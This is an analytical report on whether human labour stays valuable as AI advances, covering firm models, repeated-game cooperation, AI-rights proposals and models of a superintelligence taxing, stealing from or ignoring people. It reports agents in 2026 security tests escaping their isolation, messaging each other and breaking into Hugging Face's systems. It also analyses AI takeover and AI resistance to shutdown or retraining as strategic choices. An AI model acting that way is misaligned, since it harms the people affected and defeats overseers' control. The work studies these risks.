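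A more general result in the paper is that, under some technical conditions, firms employ no people at all if the AI surpasses every possible mixture of human skills and costs no more than a person's outside option. Mosaic intelligence can protect people from an AI that beats each of them separately, but if the AI also beats every team they could form, their only remaining protection in this model is a willingness to work for less than a copy of the AI costs.

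### Gradual and sudden displacement

To see how people might lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option from 0.25 to 1, so that a person costs at least as much as an AI copy. They then improve the AI in two ways.

In the first, the AI already coordinates well, at 0.96, but its task skills start at 3. A mixed firm in the small market employs some specialists because a balanced group of them is better at the tasks than the AI, although they coordinate worse. As the AI's skills improve, that advantage shrinks and the firm gradually replaces them. It employs the equivalent of 4.6 specialists when the AI's skills are at 3, 2.4 at 3.15, and none from about 3.30. Wages stay at 1 throughout, so pay data would not reveal the job losses.

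In the second, the AI's task skills stay at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80. By the time coordination nears 0.85, the specialists all work in human-only firms, which make 13.8 units per person. At 0.852, AI-only firms make the same amount per copy. People and copies both cost 1, so the AI firms are cheaper from then on, and employment falls from twelve specialists to none.

At that point the AI is still much worse than the coders at coding and the writers at writing, and worse than the coordinators at coordinating. The human teams are also more competent than the AI firms. People lose all their work because AI teams have become slightly better at growing, which a test of individual skills would not measure.

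The sudden fall depends on assuming that the specialists are equally productive and that none will work for less than 1. The value of their work declines smoothly, from 1.14 when the AI's coordination is 0.80 to 1 at the threshold, where they all leave at once because they have the same minimum. If some would accept 0.9 and others 0.5, they would leave at different times. Real job losses could still be abrupt, since a firm that can no longer compete may close and dismiss everyone at once.

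*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason to expect sudden changes. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a related group may change little, because workers keep doing them to stay good at the rest. Once the rest are automated too, workers no longer need the practice, and output rises much more. So if AI does parts of a job for a long time with little effect on employment, that is weak evidence that the job is safe.

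Imas and colleagues think poor coordination helps explain why AI has so far had little effect on total employment. In studies they cite, systems of several AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because the agents lost context or worked at cross purposes. Good communication between agents isn't enough. In security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead of doing their assigned tasks.

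The firms that have adopted AI fit the model so far. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups and have fewer layers of management. But almost any theory in which AI saves labour would predict smaller start-ups, so this evidence doesn't show whether coordination is the cause.

People's advantage in the model also depends on all the AI copies having the same skills. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as an open question whether copies of a single AI can form a group more intelligent than its members. But a developer could train one AI to code and another to write, then combine them as the firms in the model combine coders and writers. The AIs would then also have a mix of skills, and people would need some advantage beyond being different from one another.

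### Passing problems up and down

Inside a firm, people also pass on the problems they can't solve. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) studies an organisation in which AI tries every problem first and refers its failures to a person. Unlike in the experiments on human-AI judgement, a failure is obvious, so nobody has to work out whose answer to trust. When compute is plentiful and each referral takes as long as a new problem, the person's wage equals their chance of solving a problem the AI couldn't.

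The person in the previous section's main example answered 70% of all questions correctly, but could answer only 40% of those the AI got wrong. In this firm, their wage would be 0.4 of a solved problem per attempt. They would do better working on new problems, where they would solve 0.7 per attempt. The arrangement is worthwhile only when the AI's failures are easier for the person than an average problem.

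This can happen when the two know different things. Suppose the AI fails on 20 problems in every 100, and the person, who solves 70 in 100 working alone, can solve 16 of those 20. The wage is then 0.8. What happens when the AI learns to solve two more depends on which two:

| Two problems the AI learns to solve | Left for the person | Person can solve | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that neither could solve | 18 | 16 | 0.89 |
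| Two that only the person could solve | 18 | 14 | 0.78 |

The wage rises in the first row because the person wastes less time on hopeless cases, so a better AI can make a person more valuable even if it leaves them no new work. But once the AI can solve everything the person can, the person can't solve any of the cases it refers, and the wage for handling them falls to zero unless the two can combine partial knowledge. Combining their knowledge doesn't help either if the AI knows more in every respect.

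A person who can't help with hard cases might still be useful for starting the work and asking for help. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt jobs, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help when a worker gets stuck. An AI that acts on its own can take either role.

Suppose an AI is better than a person at every problem and can complete 85% of jobs, while the person can complete only 20%. Each job takes an hour of the person's time, and each request for help takes half an hour of AI time. The person asks for help on 80% of jobs and, with the AI's advice, completes 85% of all jobs. The help takes an average of 0.4 AI hours per job, in which the AI could have completed 0.34 jobs itself. The person's wage is therefore 0.85 − 0.34 = 0.51 jobs an hour, more than twice the 0.2 they could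 earn alone.

Whether a person is better off than in an economy without AI depends on how much the AI knows. Someone with exactly the AI's level of knowledge always loses. When the AI knows only as much as a human worker, the least knowledgeable people also lose, because they compete with it while the best human solvers switch to supervising AI. When the AI knows as much as the human solvers, and provided it knows enough, the least knowledgeable people gain cheap expert help and the most knowledgeable gain cheap workers. If the AI knew more than everyone, no one could gain by supervising it, and people could only be the ones asking for help.

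These wages depend on there being more jobs than people and AI together have time to attempt, so that an hour of a person's work starts a job that would otherwise not be started. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy with more than enough compute to attempt every available job. In that economy, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, because giving them a job would take it away from an AI that is more likely to complete it.

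The small market in *Organizing Intelligence* also has a limited amount of work, but specialists keep their jobs because an AI copy still costs 1, four times what a specialist would accept. If compute is left over after every job is filled, its price should fall towards zero, so a person couldn't undercut a better worker that costs almost nothing.

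## How repeated exchange sustains cooperation between unequal partners

In every trade so far, the person has written the reports and the AI side has handed over the designs, as agreed. But either side could take what it receives and deliver nothing in return. Where no court enforces the deal, the main reason to keep a promise is the prospect of further deals, and that prospect is worth little when the partner's work is worth little.

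### The temptation to cheat

In the report-and-design trade, the person gave up 1 design to write 4 reports, which were worth 2 designs to the AI side, and received 1.6 designs in return. Suppose both sides have to send their goods before seeing whether the other has sent theirs. The table shows how many designs each side gains compared with not trading, with the person's figure first.

| | AI side pays | AI side doesn't pay |
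|---|---|---|
| Person delivers | 0.6, 0.4 | −1, 2 |
| Person doesn't deliver | 1.6, −1.6 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other does, the AI side is 1.6 designs better off if it doesn't pay, and the person is 1 design better off if they don't deliver. If they deal only once, both will cheat and gain nothing, although both would have gained if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

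Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each side trades until the other cheats and then never deals with it again, a strategy known as Grim. By cheating, the AI side gains 1.6 designs now but loses 0.4 in every later hour. Those later losses are worth 0.4 × δ/(1 − δ) now, where the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one design received an hour later. The losses are at least as large as the gain when δ is 0.8 or more. For the person, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.625.

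If a party's own contribution costs it *c*, and what it receives is worth *v*, honesty pays when

(*v* − *c*) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *c*, or more simply δ ≥ *c*/*v*

An hour's wait matters little to anyone, so here δ mostly measures the chance that there will be another deal. If δ is 0.8, any given deal has a one-in-five chance of being the last.

Cooperation also depends on the two sides not knowing in advance which deal will be their last. If they know, neither has future deals to lose by cheating in that one. Since both expect cheating in the last deal, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. If the AI side could predict the month when it would stop needing human reports, it would be in roughly this position.

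### When one side has less to offer

Now suppose the person slows down to 3.3 reports an hour, worth 1.65 designs to the AI side, and still receives 1.6 designs for them. The person still gives up one design to get 1.6, but the slowdown has made the AI side less reliable, because it now gains just 0.05 designs from each deal and will pay only if δ is at least 0.97.

A lower payment would help the AI side keep its word but give the person less reason to deliver. For a payment of *m* designs, the person is honest if δ ≥ 1/*m*, and the AI side is honest if δ ≥ *m*/*v*. A payment can satisfy both conditions only if δ ≥ 1/√*v*.

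| Reports in an hour | Worth to the AI side, in designs | Gains from trade | Lowest δ at which trade can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 2.1 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | None |

At 2.1 reports an hour, both sides could still gain from trade, but if δ is 0.9, no price will keep them both honest. Without enforcement, trade needs both comparative advantage and a gain large enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat.

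### Unequal partners in an experiment

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) calculated how much inequality is compatible with cooperation in a repeated game, then tested their results on people, in *Social dilemmas among unequals*. Each player receives an endowment every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Each contribution is multiplied by the contributor's productivity, a number greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, and the pot is shared equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more in any single round by keeping their endowment.

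With two players, endowments *e*₁ and *e*₂, and productivities *r*₁ and *r*₂, player 1 has reason to go on contributing everything if

*e*₁/*e*₂ ≤ δ*r*₂/(2 − *r*₁)

The same must hold for player 2 with the numbers swapped. If both productivities are 1.6, full cooperation is impossible when one player has more than four times the other's endowment, even if another round is certain. Hauser and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has such a limit: full cooperation becomes impossible once one player holds too large a share of the total endowment.

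The experiment had 436 participants, who were recruited online and put in pairs. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another round after the 20th and each later one. The pairs differed in endowment, productivity or both. The third column below shows the result of applying the condition to each treatment, and the surplus is a pair's earnings minus its endowments.

| Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share contributed | Surplus |
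|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | None | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Pairs contributed less than half of their endowments only in the two treatments where full cooperation requires the chance of another round (δ) to be higher than the actual 50%. The fit is close, but five treatments are too few to rule out other explanations, such as players having different ideas of fairness. In the last treatment, the richer player often matched the number of tokens the poorer one gave rather than the proportion. The richer players contributed 39.7% of their endowment and earned 79.5 tokens a round, while the poorer ones contributed 62.9% and earned 43.5.

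An AI with more resources and higher productivity than its human partner would be like the richer player in the fourth treatment, which produced the largest surplus. That result offers limited reassurance, because a player with a productivity of 1.9 gets back 95 of every 100 tokens contributed and so saves only 5 by cheating. In an exchange, the AI side gets back none of what it gives. Even in the fourth treatment, full cooperation becomes impossible once the richer player has more than 13 times the other's endowment, a much smaller gap than those this report considers.

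*Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports that in experiments with the same kind of game, unequal endowments tend to reduce cooperation, and the rich often give a smaller share than the poor. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), however, found in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when returns rise in proportion to contributions, but lowers it when returns depend on reaching a threshold.

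Mistakes are also a problem, because under Grim a single late delivery would end the trade permanently. In computer simulations where players sometimes made mistakes, Hauser and colleagues found that cooperation relied instead on a more forgiving strategy, which resumes contributing after both players have withheld. In the report trade, though, skipping one deal would be too mild a punishment, since the AI side would lose only 0.4 designs after gaining 1.6 by cheating. If δ is 0.9, the person would have to refuse six deals in a row to make cheating unprofitable.

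### Salib and Goldstein's model

Beyond withholding payment, a strong party can take everything the other side has and prevent any future deal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask when people and AI systems with goals of their own would do this to each other. Their answer depends on what the law lets an AI own.

At present an AI system is property. Its owner may retrain or delete it, and the police and courts would take the owner's side. An AI that wants something its owner doesn't therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to stop it before it can. The owner gets most of the benefit of shutting the system down, while everyone bears the risk of retaliation. Salib and Goldstein call this the state of nature and model it as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". An attack by humans includes shutdown, retraining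 or total control, and an attack by AIs is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. Payoffs are listed with the AIs' first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Attacking yields 2,000 more than ignoring the other side if that side is peaceful, and 1,000 more if it attacks, so both attack and both end up with 1,000. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it reflects the assumptions that an attacker can seize resources, that striking first is an advantage, and that a war started by both sides destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

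Humans might try giving AIs a right not to be deleted. They would still make the AIs work, but on better terms, with 1,500 going to the AIs and 3,500 to humans. The AIs would then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans would prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But this peace is fragile, because if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, giving the AIs the 1,000 they need would leave humans with 2,999. Humans would then do better to ignore the AIs, and the AIs would attack. The right also only transfers value from humans to AIs, so AIs would have reason to doubt that it would last.

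### What contracts change

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as companies can. In a single trade without a contract, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both perform and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. With a contract, the victim can go to court, which makes the cheater pay what it owes, and each side ends up with 2 after legal costs. Each side then does better by performing, whatever the other does. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate what it earned. It needs a right to sue for harm because otherwise people could threaten it into a bad deal.

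A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in. Small contracts could keep the peace indirectly, by giving both sides something to lose. Each trade is worth only 3, but an attack ends all later trade. After 1,667 rounds the gains from trade add up to more than 5,000, and the game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
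| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The figure of 1,667 rounds ignores discounting. With a discount factor of δ per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of rounds is enough, so Salib and Goldstein's claim that discounting would in general only raise the number of rounds required holds only for very patient players. If a round is a day, a player has to value next year's gains at about 80% or more of this year's, and if a round is a month, at over 99%.

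Those rounds also have to be in the future. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned by trading. An AI that could keep those earnings would compare the attack only with the trade still to come. If it expected 100 more rounds after 1,667 profitable ones, it would gain 300 by continuing to trade and 5,000 by attacking. A long history of trade would then protect people only if it made further trade more likely.

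Even with enough trade ahead, peace depends on what each side expects, because humans and AIs each do better to attack if the other is going to. If endless trade is worth 5,100, a player should trade only if it is at least 91% sure that the other will. The required confidence falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to 17% if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is the natural choice because both sides gain far more from it than from conflict. With their numbers, this holds only if trade is worth more than 6,000, or 2,000 undiscounted rounds. They recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, because giving up that profit would be a credible sign that people intend to trade.

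Research on human conflicts provides some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general mechanism, but in both cases each community had plenty to offer the other, so the results don't show what happens when one side has little to offer.

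### Three levels of power

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems by their power relative to humans. People can reliably control a low-power system, so giving it rights makes little difference to safety. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, and rights wouldn't stop it. Their argument for rights applies to moderate-power systems, whose abilities are roughly human, within a wide margin. These systems can resist control but would face a real risk in a war with humans.

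They don't assume that people will always be useful. They write that if people had nothing to offer, AIs would again do best by seizing human resources, and the rights would provide no safety. Trade in land or machines could postpone this, but only until the AIs had bought what they wanted, after which peace would depend on human labour.

Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to stay valuable for a long time because, as Noah Smith argues, scarce compute has better uses. For example, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might give people vaccine formulas in exchange for repairing its servers. Like Smith's argument, theirs fails if the AI is short of energy instead of chips. They conclude that the AI would then do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

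They also argue that a more capable AI would generally gain more from such trades, because its time would be worth more. Whether this favours peace depends on how its abilities grow. Suppose the AI in the report example becomes ten times as fast at both jobs. A report still costs it half a design, so the person's four reports are still worth 2 designs and the gains from trade are unchanged. But enough chips and electricity to run the AI for an hour are now worth 500 designs instead of 50, so it would gain ten times as much by stealing them.

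If the AI becomes ten times as fast only at designs, each report takes it as long as 5 designs, and the person's hour is worth 20 designs. The value of trade then rises with the value of theft, at 4% of the value of an AI hour in both cases.

So trade could stop protecting people long before it became worthless to AIs. If the gain in each round fell from 3 to 0.03 while the spoils stayed at 5,000, the AIs would need more than 166,000 rounds to prefer peace, or a δ above 0.999994. Salib and Goldstein suggest laws to support the value of human work, such as a ban on AIs improving at tasks that people still do better. That might keep the gains large enough, though people would give up what the better AIs could have produced. The threat of damage in a war could also deter an AI that gains little from trade, as long as people could still inflict that damage.

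### Dividing the surplus

Two sides that both prefer peace may still have to bargain over how to divide resources. Salib and Goldstein describe two sides that would destroy 20% of all resources in a war and have equal chances of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. They can bargain over the remaining 20%.

The standard answer in game theory comes from John Nash, who in 1950 proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. He derived this from four requirements:

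- The agreement leaves no possible gain unused.
- Two sides in identical positions get the same.
- The units in which each side measures its gains don't matter.
- Ruling out agreements that the two sides wouldn't have chosen anyway changes nothing.

In the report trade, the product of the two sides' gains is (*m* − 1)(2 − *m*) for a payment of *m* designs. This product is 0.16 at either 1.2 or 1.8 designs and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 1.5 designs, or 0.375 of a design per report. At that payment, the person and the AI side each gain half a design, although the AI is at least 25 times as productive at everything. Nash's solution always splits the surplus equally when the sides can divide it freely and value it in the same units, however unequal their abilities.

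A stronger side can still do better in two ways. One is to have a better outside option. If the AIs in the war example had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% of all resources from fighting, and humans could expect 8%. If they made a deal instead and split the remaining 20% equally, the AIs would get 82% and humans 18%.

Patience helps the AI side keep its promises, and it also helps it bargain for a better price. In a model Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and every refusal delays the deal for both. When offers follow one another quickly, each side's share of the surplus is inversely proportional to its impatience. If the person is nine times as impatient as the AI side, perhaps because they need today's pay to buy dinner, they get a tenth of the surplus instead of the half they would get if both sides were equally patient.

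### A partner who is easy to replace

Suppose a second person offers to write the same four reports for 1.1 designs. The AI side can now gain 0.9 designs without the first person, so trading with the first person adds only 0.1. Splitting that 0.1 equally gives the first person 1.05 designs and cuts their gain from 0.5 to 0.05. Other bargaining models treat the rival offer only as a limit on what the first person can ask, so the first person would receive 1.1 designs. Under either approach, the first person loses most of their gain, even though they write as well as before and the total value of the trade is unchanged.

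If the two people bargained together, the AI side would lose its alternative and the equal split would return. Joint bargaining works only while no machine can make a similar offer. It also can't raise the surplus. In the four-cent hour, the person received the whole surplus and still gained only 2 cents.

Replacement also weakens the threat that deters the AI side from cheating. In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, pairs had to stay together, so a player who cheated faced the same partner in the next round. An AI side with a queue of willing workers could cheat one and move on to the next, unless the others heard about it. With δ at 0.95, the AI side will still hand over the agreed 1.6 designs if it would lose at least 21% of its future deals by cheating. People might well spread the news widely enough to cause that loss, so reputation could protect workers whom the AI side has no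 individual reason to keep.

Partner choice can also put the weak at a disadvantage. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* explains that cheats have reason to reform when honest people can avoid them. But people also choose partners for their wealth and productivity, so someone who has always cooperated may still be nobody's first choice.

Without a court, the AI side has to pay the person enough to keep them from taking the payment and delivering nothing. If δ is 0.9, that minimum is 1.11 designs. An enforceable contract removes the temptation to cheat, so the AI side can then offer 1.01. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would make such a deal safer for both sides, but would also let the stronger side pay the person barely more than they could have made alone, because a court can enforce the agreed payment but has no reason to raise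 it.

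## When a far stronger AI would trade, tax, steal or ignore

A court can make the AI side pay for its reports only if the AI has reason to fear the court. An AI too strong to punish could simply take what it wants, an option that Ricardo's theorem leaves out. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an online essay from 2024, points out that the theorem measures the gains from trade against being left alone, so it reassures only people who can choose to be left alone. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. In the essay's version, the dictator of England conquers Portugal and tells everyone what to make. The dictator would still give each country the work in which it has a comparative advantage, but how the Portuguese fared would depend entirely on the dictator.

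An AI can also gain far more by taking a person's resources than by trading. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the person trades the AI a video for two hamburgers, but the AI saves only 10 joules. If it took the 10,000 joules the person needs to make the video, it could make 500 videos itself.

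Theft is also limited, as Grace argues in discussing ants, because a thief can take only what the weaker side already has, and much of the value may lie in work the weaker side hasn't done yet.

### Thompson's four cases

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) builds a theory on that limit. He imagines an AI with no concern for people and the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own. He first assumes that people can still punish theft, then removes their protections one at a time.

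At first a government can impose fines, cap the AI's electricity and compute, or cut off its internet access. Stealing the zinc is worth *S* to the AI if it goes unpunished and −*P* if it is punished, while buying the zinc is worth *E*, with *S* > *E* > −*P*. After a theft, people lose *C* if they recover the zinc and punish the AI, and *H* if they let the theft go. If *C* is less than *H*, they will punish it, and an AI that foresees this buys the zinc. If *C* is greater, they won't punish it, so the AI steals. Thompson therefore expects people to put up with some thefts too small to be worth pursuing, as societies put up with some crime.

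Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and people can move there with part of their capacity to produce. The model resembles a 1956 theory by the economist Charles Tiebout, in which residents choose between towns by what each provides and charges. The local AI can steal everything, which is worth *S* in the first period and only *s* in each later one, because people have left. Or it can take a smaller amount, *T*, every period, leaving people just enough to stay. It never buys, because in this model even *s* is worth more to it than *E*.

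Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), where δ is the AI's discount factor. The AI therefore skims if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose a period is a year, *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10. Then δ must be at least 0.78 for skimming to be worth as much as stealing. If δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 300 and stealing 190, but if δ is 0.5, skimming is worth 60 and stealing 110.

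The condition is the same for an AI with no rivals, whose subjects have nowhere to go. *T* is now a tax, and output falls after a theft because people who have lost everything see little point in producing more. Thompson takes this case from Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which compares roving and stationary bandits. Roving bandits compete to steal, which destroys any reason to invest or produce. A bandit who settles down as dictator can tax the same people year after year, so he has an "encompassing interest" in keeping them productive, even by providing peace and public works.

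An AI might also bind itself to a fixed tax or a cap on its share, since people who trust the limit will produce more for it to tax. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would feed, educate and heal them as far as this raised their output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. But it would spend nothing on someone too old or ill to produce more than they cost.

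Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software that can be backed up has no natural lifespan. He warns that building AI systems to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers propose to make them less likely to seek power, could instead give them a reason to grab everything at once. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about patience. In its model, people may still switch the AI off, and an AI that values the future more has more to gain from stopping them.

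Even a long-lived AI may steal if it could lose its territory. If a rival has a one-in-four chance of taking over each year, δ can't exceed 0.75, and with the numbers above the AI steals. Rival AIs can therefore help people by giving them somewhere else to go, or harm them by leaving every ruler unsure how long it will rule.

### Payment in advance

In the bleakest of Thompson's cases, the AI is all-powerful and has only one opportunity to take anything. If people produce a surplus, it steals the surplus. So they produce only what they need to live, and the AI has three choices. It can seize the little they have, which is worth *s*, ignore them and do something else, which is worth *I*, or pay now for zinc that they will make later. The zinc is worth *E* when it arrives and β*E* today, where β is the discount factor for the wait. The AI pays in advance if β*E* is at least as much as *I*,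 or

β ≥ *I*/*E*

If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people, who stay poor but keep what they have.

The idea comes from Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from the Angolan coast for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could retreat to the coast, while the villagers who supplied the goods had few guns and rarely travelled. Refusing to deal with a violent caravan was useless, since it could come back and steal again. But the villagers controlled how much they produced. Leeson argues, from the reports of about 20 European travellers, that they used credit to make trade more profitable than plunder. A caravan that had paid for ivory not yet collected had a reason to keep the village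 intact until the debt was settled. Villages also demanded tribute from visiting traders, which made up for some of the risk.

This history supports the idea that the weak can sometimes trade with the strong without a court or a long relationship. But withholding goods didn't protect people from being captured or having their food stolen. The caravans also traded in slaves, and one traveller quoted by Leeson saw their members loot the countryside for food and captives. Similarly, an AI that can't steal zinc because nobody has produced it yet may still be able to force people to produce it.

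Thompson's version also understates people's incentive to break their promise. It values the advance payment the same whether or not people make the zinc, so it leaves out the work they save by not making it. In the report trade, a person who took 1.6 designs in advance and wrote nothing would save work worth 1 design. They would deliver only if the AI could take back more than that if they didn't, and people living at subsistence may not own that much.

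### If the AI can do without human output

Thompson concludes that an AI would confiscate everything only if people can't punish it, people can't leave, and it is impatient. He presents this as a reason for optimism, since each of these conditions seems avoidable. But he assumes that stealing ruins a flow of goods that the AI can't replace, which is in doubt if the AI does everything better than people.

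Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that a far stronger AI would leave zinc production to people and tax them, because its processing power might be better used to design nanomachines. Like Noah Smith's case for human jobs, this argument fails if running another copy of the AI takes few resources. It is also based only on the AI's time, and leaves out the land and energy people use to make zinc, which the AI could use too.

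Suppose the AI drives people away and works the mine with its own machines. Then *s* is no longer the trickle that ruined people produce but whatever the machines produce, after the cost of running them. With *S* still at 100 and *T* at 30, the AI has to be more and more patient to prefer taxing people:

| What the AI gets each year after stealing (*s*) | Lowest δ at which it taxes instead |
|---|---|
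| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 28 | 0.97 |
| 30 or more | None |

Once *s* reaches 30, the AI gets at least as much each year without people as it would by taxing them, plus an extra 70 at the start. Taxing them is therefore never the better choice, however patient the AI is.

The machines don't have to match everything people produce to be worth more to the AI, because people consume part of their output and the AI can tax only the rest. The report writer, whose day of work is worth 32 cents, might grow their own food on a small plot and pay all 32 cents in tax. If solar panels on the plot would earn the AI a dollar a day after costs, the AI would do better to clear the plot, even though the writer spends every working hour on the job in which they have a comparative advantage.

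A more patient AI can then be worse for people. Suppose the AI could seize the 100 and spend 160 on machines that yield 40 a year from the following year. Compared with taxing, it would be 90 worse off in the first year and 10 better off in every later year, which is worthwhile if δ is above 0.9. An AI with δ below 0.78 would therefore steal and leave people in ruins, one with δ between 0.78 and 0.9 would tax them, and a more patient one would replace them with machines. If the machines got cheaper over time, an AI could tax people for decades, treat them fairly well, and replace them once the investment became worthwhile.

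Olson's theory already contains a version of this problem. An autocrat who expects a short reign gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during that reign. A ruler who expects a long reign can also gain from confiscation if he has a more valuable use for the asset. An AI that expected to rule forever would still confiscate farmland if it valued the land more as a site for data centres than as a source of tax.

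In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Tyler Cowen objects that the theory treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection has less force against Thompson's AI, which by assumption pursues its goal as efficiently as possible. But that goal is to make paperclips, so the AI will tax people only as long as they are its most efficient source of zinc.

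### Theft or neglect

Payment in advance fails for a similar reason. The model assumes that human zinc is worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same effort. If some other use is worth at least as much, *E* is no greater than *I*, and no β below 1 is high enough. Humans then have no leverage in threatening to produce nothing, because the AI can do at least as well by putting its effort elsewhere.

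What the AI does depends on whether people still have anything worth the effort of taking. Thompson assumes that they don't, because robbing people who live at subsistence brings in very little. That may be true of their zinc, but people who produce only for themselves still need fields, water and energy. If these are worth more to the AI than the effort of seizing them, *s* is greater than *I* and the AI steals them; otherwise it ignores the people who use them. The same AI might therefore empty a fertile valley but leave a community on barren land in peace.

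The cost of taking therefore matters as much as the value of what is taken. Suppose a family's land is worth $1,000 to the AI, and removing the family by force would cost it $50. The AI might pay the family to move, as Grace would pay ants to leave a kitchen, but never more than $50. People could raise that limit by making removal harder, for example by being able to damage the land before they lost it, but a growing gap in ability would lower it again.

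Powerful countries today generally trade with weak ones instead of destroying them, which the economist Garett Jones suggests is evidence against disaster from superintelligence. *AGI and war* replies that most of what a country produces now comes from its people, who are hard to control and whose productivity a war destroys. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, but it would lose a trading partner and gain little worth fighting for. Once AI can do the work, more of a country's value lies in its land, minerals and machines, which a conqueror can keep. In the document-checking economy described earlier, where people ended up with 0.1% of income, a conqueror who lost the whole workforce would lose about 0.1% of output.

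Being ignored by an AI isn't necessarily safe either, since an AI that wanted nothing from people might still poison their water or use up their air. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that people could pay the AI to cause less damage, and adds that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay. But however great the harm, they would have nothing to pay with if the AI had no use for anything people own or make.

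### Yudkowsky on sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes the best-known argument against relying on comparative advantage. He is answering people who think superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault wouldn't necessarily give even though he would hardly notice the loss.

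Perhaps people could trade their work for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to getting the $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault would have to value the Oreo at more than $77 and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, Ricardo's theorem doesn't imply that people can use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could. He adds that the theorem assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. When Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

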